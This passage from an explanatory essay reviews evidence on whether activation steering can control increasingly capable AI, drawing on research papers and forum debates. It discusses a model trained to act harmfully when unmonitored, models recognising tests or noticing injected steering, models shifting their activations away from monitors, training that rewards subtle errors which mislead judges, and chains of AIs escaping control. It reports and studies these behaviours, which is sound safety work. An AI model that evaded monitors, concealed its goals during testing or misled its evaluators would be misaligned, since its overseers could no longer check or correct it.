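The researchers therefore used gradient descent to find a vector that made a chosen response more or less likely on a single prompt. They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it, and harmless ones otherwise. They optimized the vector on a prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the test prompts where it had behaved well. Subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action on 83.4% of those where it had behaved badly. The model's creators had tried the same thing using average differences, but their vector led to harmful choices whether it was added or subtracted.

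This is the best evidence here that one vector can work on nearly every input, since the percentages count individual cases rather than averaging shifts in both directions. It also shows that a vector can transfer from a situation developers can observe to one they can't. But the figures are for the best of several vectors, on one specially trained model that chose between two options. Results varied with the training prompt, and varied widely when the researchers used the same approach to change how models respond to harmful requests. Gradient descent ensures only that a vector works on the prompt used to train it. Whether it works elsewhere depends on how similar the gradients are at other inputs. Checking a vector on a few further prompts gave the researchers some idea of how well it would do.

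### Edits that adapt to the input

If steering is unreliable because one vector has to serve every input, letting the edit change with the input could help. Some of the newer methods that Wehner and colleagues describe set the steering strength using a probe of the activations. Others steer only when it seems necessary, vary the strength as the answer gets longer, or use a different direction for each context. Steering less often should reduce the damage to ordinary answers, and changing the direction can avoid the reversals that a fixed vector produces. Zou and colleagues found early evidence for this approach when they got better results by computing a new vector for each input.

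These methods also have weaknesses. A probe that misreads the input will trigger steering at the wrong moment. Braun notes that a more flexible edit can also fit a limited set of training examples too closely and fail on new ones. Braun measured reversals only for fixed vectors and is unsure whether the explanation for them extends to more flexible edits.

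## Would steering still work on much more capable AI?

Pope and Belrose expect even superhuman AI to stay controllable, but Tan, Braun and others measured steering in much weaker language models. Critics give several reasons why methods that work on today's models might fail on more capable ones. Researchers can test how well steering works as language models grow, and they have early evidence about models that notice steering or recognise a test. Experiments on weak models provide much less evidence about an AI with a real chance to escape human control.

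### Larger language models

The most encouraging evidence is a study by Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), they worked with 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations, in some of the largest open models and reported that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". They could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

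The same researchers had described their approach in an earlier paper. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained a predictor f at each layer to recognise a concept from the activations h. They then looked for the direction in which the predictor was most sensitive, using a matrix averaged over the training examples:

M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

The steering vector is M's top eigenvector, the direction in which M is largest. Suppose the predictor's gradient is (2, 1) for one example and (−2, 1) for another. The average gradient is (0, 1) because the first numbers cancel. M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the direction that affects the predictor most. The researchers added such a vector at every layer and could steer some concepts that simpler methods could not.

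Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the opposite trend. They used vectors from average differences to change how often three Llama 2 chat models refused dangerous requests. With x as the number of weights in billions, they summarised the results as

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 for the model with 7 billion weights, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. Nearly all of the drop is between the two smaller models, and the curve levels off above zero. The curve is a poor basis for forecasts because it has three adjustable numbers and the researchers fitted it to only three models.

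Ali and colleagues suspect that the vector has less effect in larger models because they do more computation after the steered layer. They also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at every size, perhaps because safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If the larger models already refused more often without steering, there was less room to increase refusal, and that alone could have shrunk the measured effect.

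The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of model. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, retested the 512 concepts on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The earlier method, which computed each vector from one fixed formatting token near the end of the prompt, successfully steered 49.3% of the concepts. Using a different formatting token raised success on fears from about 10% to 75%, but lowered it on moods from 99% to about 73%.

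Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose the token separately at each layer, according to how much attention it paid to the instruction that evoked the concept. This raised overall success to 78.2%, and further changes brought it to about 95%. They also found that the most useful layers in larger models were often a small subset, in different places from those in the small model. Steering could therefore seem to fail on a large model if developers used settings they had tuned on a small one. Ali and colleagues tried every layer but always took their vectors from the last token, so their result may partly reflect that choice.

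These studies give little reason to expect steering to work less well just because language models get bigger. But most of the 512 concepts are moods, fears and roles that a model will readily adopt when asked, and the researchers built the steering vectors from prompts that asked for them. Changing a goal that a capable AI is trying to hide could be much harder.

### Controlling what an AI thinks

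One critic of the essay argues that being able to read and change a model's numbers doesn't let developers control what it thinks about, because nobody knows what each number represents. On this view, methods that shape the behaviour of weaker systems will not keep smarter ones under control.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests part of this claim with vectors that represent simple word tasks. The researchers added a vector at its usual layer, then subtracted it at later layers. If adding the vector had quickly set off a self-sustaining process, the model should have continued with the task after the subtraction. They found no evidence of such a process in either of the two models they tested. They also swapped the answer labels while keeping the task the same. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did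 not reverse to match. The vector seems to have worked more by promoting particular outputs than by changing the task the model was doing.

The vectors were also less specific in Qwen than in Llama. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on the paper's scale, while four comparison vectors of the same length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54 and three of the comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. These are small tests of one kind of vector, but they support the critic's distinction between changing an output and changing the thinking behind it. The distinction matters much more for preventing harmful plans than for changing writing style, because steering could stop an AI from talking about a plan but leave the plan in place.

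### Recognising a test

The same critic doubts that developers could trick a highly capable AI into mistaking a simulation for the real world. Soares agrees and expects such an AI to have many ways of telling real opportunities from staged ones. Pope and Belrose's plan to reset the AI's memories between experiments would stop it from remembering earlier tests, but the AI could still recognise a new test from its contents.

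Developers have started using steering to deal with this. In its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and found that the model behaved worse in some tests. For this purpose, a vector has to make the model less suspicious during testing, with few other effects and without the model detecting it, but it doesn't have to keep the model safe in everyday use.

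Some models can sometimes notice steering. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added vectors for particular concepts to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about a fifth of the time. The most capable models generally did best, so future models may notice more often. A model that detects steering could conclude that it is being tested.

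Models may also learn to counteract methods that rely on their activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, models that were asked to shift their own activations did so along directions that an outside monitor might watch, and larger models generally did so more strongly. Because the models were following instructions, the result shows that they have this ability but not that they wish to evade control.

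### A theory with no second chance

Soares fears that researchers' first theory of how AI thinks will fail once an AI is actually able to overpower them. Scientists usually learn from how a first theory failed and try again, but he argues that a serious failure in this case would leave nobody able to retrain the system.

He gives the example of an AI that has learned to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. In training, its thoughts might match von Neumann's perfectly. But the same habits of thought could lead it to notice that it isn't human, that strangers are trying to use it, and that it should work out what it wants before helping them. A method that predicted its behaviour well in training could fail because the AI's situation had changed.

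Belrose considers a sudden leap in capability extremely unlikely, and expects white-box methods to generalise well even if one happens. Another commenter asked what theory of learning justified this confidence, saying that the power of gradient descent alone did not. Pope replied that AI will pick up human values before it becomes dangerous.

Gradual progress would help, because developers could find errors in their theory while the damage was still small. It would not fully answer Soares, because an AI's opportunities can change faster than its abilities, for example when a company gives a familiar model control of important systems. Developers can test the model beforehand with small, reversible temptations, but not with a real chance to take over. Still, his argument doesn't show that the first theory will fail.

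### Which level of capability?

In a comment under Byrnes's post, Sam Marks asked whether the essay was about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans or about far more capable systems. He was very optimistic about the language models but more worried about the far more capable systems, especially if they behaved well in a laboratory and were then deployed in a world where people could hardly monitor their interactions with other AIs.

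Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion that the essay explicitly includes superhuman AI in its claim. His reply addresses the scope of the claim, but not whether evidence from weaker models supports it.

Marks also worried that training can reward a model for introducing subtle errors that mislead its judges into giving a higher score. This raises the score only once the model can do it well, so the problem could appear suddenly as models become more capable. It would also affect the search for steering vectors, because judges who can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one may choose a vector that makes answers more convincing. Tests on questions with known answers wouldn't show how the vector performs on problems that nobody can check.

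### AI that keeps learning

Byrnes thinks the essay's evidence would be worthless if the most powerful future AI learned more like a brain than like a language model, because two systems can both count as AI and have almost nothing in common. He asked Pope and Belrose to say they would disavow the essay in that case, but added that this would not mean conceding that brain-like AI is hard to control.

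Part of his concern is that a brain-like AI would change its weights while working on a problem, and what it learned in the first five minutes would be essential to its thinking in the next five. These weight changes could make a steering vector out of date. If learning turns the direction for a behaviour by 60 degrees, the old vector moves the activations only half as far along the new direction as an updated vector of the same length would, since cos 60° = 0.5. At 90 degrees it doesn't move them along the new direction at all, and beyond that it moves them the opposite way.

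Developers could keep computing new vectors. UC San Diego reports that Beaglehole and colleagues could find and steer a concept in less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 examples. But developers would have to know when a vector had gone out of date, and their examples would still have to evoke the right behaviour.

In her reply to Byrnes, Belrose "flatly" denied that the argument depends on AI resembling a language model. She thinks it applies wherever developers align AI with white-box optimisation. Developers could let the AI learn in many different environments and see what happened. They could also stop its reasoning at any point, make it explain itself in human language or return it to an earlier state. She conceded that continued learning is less stable, but said the instability would also make the AI less capable. Critics would need to show that it damages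 alignment much more than capability, and in ways that tests would miss.

Her proposal makes experiments on a learning system possible, but the test environments must still resemble the ones the AI will encounter later. It also supports training more than steering. Separately, in 2024 Belrose and two colleagues found that average-difference vectors could also steer recurrent networks, which process text by updating a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier word. That counts against the idea that steering works only on today's dominant design. But the networks' weights stayed fixed while they ran, so the experiment did not test Byrnes's case.

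### Do current models resemble general AI?

Thane Ruthenis made a broader objection in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* in December 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Ruthenis accepted many of the optimists' arguments about language models, including that their training would not produce hidden schemers, but he took this as evidence that language models were not on the path to AGI. He thought the properties that made them safe also limited their abilities, so they would never make great scientific discoveries on their own.

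Ruthenis worried that an optimist might correctly conclude that current models are safe, then change their design slightly to remove a limitation. The change would also remove the property that made them safe, and nobody would notice because everyone would still think of the system as a language model.

AI's research achievements by late 2026 have exceeded Ruthenis's forecast about discoveries. Either language models can become highly capable without becoming schemers, or the most capable ones now belong to the class he feared. Either way, experiments on current models are more relevant to general AI than he expected. His warning about small design changes still applies, because a steering vector that worked on one model may not work on its successor.

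A commenter under Ruthenis's post argued that AI agents might become powerful while doing all their complex planning in written language, not within a single pass through the network. Developers could then read the plans, if the text accurately reflected the reasoning, and would need steering less. Steering would matter most if the planning happened in the activations. Ruthenis conceded that his title may have been overstated, but still argued that nobody could assume an AGI's hidden computations would resemble those of current models.

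### Each generation controlling the next

In a passage that Greenblatt quotes under Byrnes's post, Pope and Belrose respond to the problem of increasingly capable AI by arguing that "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation". They expect this process to continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability.

The risks in such a chain add up. If each generation independently had a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape in ten generations would be about 10%. Keeping the total at 1% would require a risk of about 0.1% per generation. An endless chain could still be safe if the risk fell fast enough. If the risk were 0.5% in the first generation and halved in each later one, the total would never exceed 1%. The argument therefore holds only if control improves faster than the problem gets harder.

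Greenblatt thinks the argument works if each generation can give the next fairly strong alignment, meaning that the new AI shares the intended aims. Weaker control might only stop an AI from causing a catastrophe while people get useful work out of it. As a counterexample, Greenblatt imagines that every AI smarter than humans is secretly misaligned and turns on people once its tasks become too hard for them to check. Safeguards might contain such AIs for a while, but people could not trust the AIs to align their successors.

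Even with weaker control, AIs could still do a lot of safety research. Greenblatt suggested, as an example, that the work needed might equal what the 300 best safety researchers could do in 500 years, or 150,000 years of work. If AIs matched those researchers and ran 100 times faster, 1,500 of them could do it in one year, as long as they worked honestly and the work could be divided up. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that other AIs would speed up the development of dangerous systems at the same time. Greenblatt answered that safety research could still finish first if a lasting solution took less work than building an uncontrollable AI.

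Steering could help with weaker control by making tests more revealing or some harmful outputs less likely. Strong alignment would require developers to change what the next AI is trying to do and verify the change, and steering experiments have not shown that developers can do both. Marks agreed with Greenblatt and guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose. He asked them for an argument beyond the feeling that repeated design and testing ought to work.
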